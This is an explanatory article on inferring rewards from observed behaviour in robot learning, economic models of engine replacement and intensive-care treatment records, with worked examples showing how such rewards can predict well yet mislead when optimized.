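Developers of language models infer a reward so that a machine can optimize it. Other researchers infer rewards only to explain or predict what people do. A reward that predicts behavior well enough for their purposes can still be dangerous to optimize.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records leave out blood pressure. A system that assumes the doctors are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that B's reward is higher for every patient, by log 3 ≈ 1.1, and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. This reward correctly predicts demand for both treatments, so a pharmacist could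 use it to order stock. But a machine that maximized it would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for a quarter of patients.

### Robots that learn by watching

In the 2000s, Abbeel, Ng and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to help a model helicopter learn flips and rolls. The algorithm's intermediate reward weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly, so the team set the weights by hand, using the algorithm's output to decide which way to change them.

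Robots have seldom learned rewards from scratch outside simulators, because learning a reward and a policy together can take thousands of attempts. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MPAIL2, that needs far fewer. In the paper's pick-and-place task, a robot arm had to grasp a small object, lift it 15 cm and put it down beyond a line. A person operated the arm for ten demonstrations. MPAIL2 received the camera images and the arm's position readings, but no reward and none of the operator's commands.

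Its inferred reward is a neural network, r, that scores each step from one moment's observations to the next. Training makes the following as large as possible:

average r over demonstrated steps − average r over the robot's own steps − λ × penalty

The robot practises to raise its score, while the network is repeatedly updated to detect remaining differences between the robot's behaviour and the demonstrations. Doubling r would double the gap between the two averages, so without the penalty, training could widen the gap indefinitely. The penalty prevents this by controlling how steeply r changes between demonstrated steps and the robot's own, and λ sets its strength. The penalty restricts the reward somewhat like a prior, but it doesn't assign probabilities to possible rewards. MPAIL2 has no prior over what people want and keeps a single reward.

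The system also learns to predict the results of its actions. Before each move, it simulates many sequences of actions and compares them using the inferred reward. The table shows success rates at pick-and-place after less than 40 minutes of training, averaged over three runs.

| Method | What it receives | Best saved version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | Observations | 82% | 68% |
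| MPAIL2 without planning | Observations | 16% | 16% |
| MPAIL2 without planning or prediction | Observations | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation | Observations and commands | 12% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | Observations, commands and a reward | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tested the saved versions after training and chose the best one. Using the final version instead would give 68%. The two reduced versions of MPAIL2 also inferred a reward and did about as badly as the other methods, so most of the improvement came from prediction and planning. The reinforcement learning method may only have needed more practice, since it learned to push a block in simulation when it received exact positions instead of images.

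Early in training, MPAIL2 would carry on with the demonstrated movement even when it had missed the object. After about ten minutes, it learned to try the grasp again, an advantage that imitation lacks. On an easier task, pushing a block, imitation succeeded 94% of the time, the best version of MPAIL2 100%, and the final version 62%.

Han and colleagues also trained the arm to place objects in the opposite direction, starting from what it had learned on the first task. The best version reached 94%, compared with 53% when it started from scratch. But every part of the system carried over, so this isn't evidence that the reward itself transfers. A person still had to reset the objects, and the researchers kept the robot safe by restricting where it could move.

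### When to replace a bus engine

Economists infer rewards with models of *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people choose repeatedly among a few options and each choice affects later ones. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine, whose running costs rose with its mileage, or pay to replace it. Rust used about ten years of records to infer the costs that best explained when Zurcher replaced engines. He could then predict how many engines the company would buy at prices it had never faced.

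Buses with the same mileage did not always get the same treatment. Rust assumed that the manager also noticed things missing from the records, such as an odd noise. The reward for action a in state s is then r(s, a) + ε(a), where only the manager sees ε(a). If the ε(a) terms are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the manager's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with Q-values in place of rewards and β = 1/σ, where σ measures the spread of the ε(a) terms. Rawat and Rust explain in their August 2026 review that the economists' model is nearly the same as maximum causal entropy.

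In a Boltzmann model, though, a surprising choice is usually a mistake, whereas Rust's manager always makes the best choice given what he knows. Both accounts give the choices the same probabilities, so the choices alone cannot show which is right. The difference hardly matters for forecasting engine sales, but it matters a great deal for a machine that takes over the manager's job, since it should avoid his mistakes but needs the information he had, such as odd noises.

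### Fixing the discount factor and one payoff

Choices reveal only the differences between the Q-values of the available actions. In a state with two actions, we observe one choice probability but have to infer two rewards. Economists therefore usually assume a discount factor and the payoff of one action in each state. They also commonly assume that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual frequencies.

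Suppose an engine is either fresh or worn. A fresh engine costs nothing to run for a year, after which it is worn. With a worn engine, the manager can either pay a running cost m and keep it, or pay R to start the next year with a fresh one. If σ = 1 and the manager replaces a share p of worn engines each year, the model gives

m = (R + log p)/(1 + γ) − log(1 − p)

Suppose the records show that the manager replaces 10% of worn engines each year (p = 0.1), and invoices show that an engine's price is 10 (R = 10). If γ = 0.9, the running cost must be about 4.2. If the manager ignores the future (γ = 0), it must be about 7.8. Both answers fit the records perfectly but lead to different forecasts. If the price of an engine falls to 8, the share of worn engines replaced each year rises to 37% under the first answer and 45% under the second.

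A wrong payoff distorts some forecasts more than others. Suppose an economist uses γ = 0.9 but wrongly assumes that the price R is 5. The inferred running cost is then wrong too, but the two errors cancel for a price cut of 2, so the forecast is still 37%. For a price cut of 20%, the economist subtracts only 1 from the assumed price and predicts 21% instead of 37%. Rawat and Rust cite general results showing that some predictions are reliable even when the data do not determine the full reward.

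Some problems have a natural choice for the fixed payoff. In a 2026 study, Lee, Sudhir and Wang modelled people who read fiction in instalments, and assumed that giving up on a story has a payoff of zero. They used the inferred reward to predict that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

When economists already know the reward, they can infer beliefs instead. Rust and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games, and explained poor choices of where to serve as the result of mistaken beliefs about which serves work.

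The strongest tests of these models use experiments. In a 2006 study of a school subsidy in Mexico, Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to families who had not received the subsidy, and it accurately predicted how the subsidy changed other families' behaviour. Often no such test is available. A model of Danish car owners predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Danish records can't be used to check this directly, because Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate.

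### What do doctors' decisions reveal?

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer how intensive-care doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. They used records of 707 admissions to a Boston hospital, keeping 141 for testing. Guided by another hospital's rules for removing ventilators, they wrote a reward with seven terms, which cover factors such as stable vital signs, failed attempts to remove the ventilator and time spent on it. They then used Bayesian inference with a uniform prior to estimate the weight of each term.

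The resulting policy matched the doctors' combined choices 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy that gave all seven terms equal weight. Policies based on three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of the time, so the weights matter. For the ventilator alone, the match was 99.7%. But each step lasted ten minutes, and the policy's input included whether the ventilator was on, so a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would probably have done nearly as well.

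Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs within a normal range (weight 0.26) and about time on the ventilator (weight 0.28). The records are weak evidence for this, because equal weights of 0.14 fit almost as well. The meaning of the ventilator weight is also unclear, because Yu and colleagues describe time on the ventilator as a cost, but their printed formula adds it to the reward.

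Benac and colleagues studied the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care, using hourly records of 14 measurements. With a reward learned by standard inverse reinforcement learning, they matched 63% of the doctors' choices. They then kept that reward fixed and looked for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. This raised the match to 89%. When they hid everything except the time, the adjustments had to be more than twice as large, which is consistent with the adjustments standing in for missing information.

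The method fits the adjustments to the same choices that they explain, so the 89% does not test how well it predicts new choices. An adjustment can hide a doctor's mistake as easily as it can replace a missing measurement. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

Recorded treatment is weak evidence of the best treatment for other reasons too. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most recorded decisions concern stable patients, for whom any reasonable choice leads to a similar outcome. A system can therefore match most of the records and still be wrong in the few cases where the choice affects the outcome. The system also cannot safely experiment on patients, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*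 (2026) notes, so its policy depends heavily on the reward.

One possible remedy is to leave questionable decisions out of the data. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) infer a reward, remove cases where treatment differs greatly from what other doctors do, and infer the reward again. The benefit varied by disease, and the effects differed between demographic groups. This approach can't detect a mistake that most doctors share, and it may discard an unusual treatment that was right for an unusual patient.

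A reward that reflects bad treatment can still help researchers study that treatment. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning and imitation to look for unequal care among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors treat one group worse, an accurate reward should reveal it, but a machine that optimized that reward would continue the unequal treatment.

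These studies all analysed past records, and none used an inferred reward to treat patients. Yu and colleagues list problems to solve before clinical use, including errors they introduced by filling in missing measurements.

### Different priors and different tests

Only the ventilator study used an explicit prior, but all three fields rely on assumptions that do some of the same work.

| | What stands in for the prior | How researchers check the result |
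|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | A penalty on how steeply the reward changes | Count how often the robot completes the task |
| Bus engines and similar choices | A chosen form for the costs, a fixed discount factor and one fixed payoff | Compare predictions with new behaviour, sometimes in an experiment |
| Ventilators and sedatives | Seven handwritten terms, with a uniform prior on their weights | Compare the policy with doctors' decisions in other records |

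A robot that drops a block can try again, so researchers can measure success directly and need to assume less about the reward. Economists usually cannot run the policy they are studying, but they aim to predict behaviour, so they can fairly test an inferred reward by comparing its predictions with new behaviour.

Agreement with doctors is a poor test of a treatment policy, because a policy that improved on the doctors' decisions would have to differ from them. In the ventilator study, the policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for patients who came off the ventilator successfully the first time and 63.4% for patients who had to go back on it.
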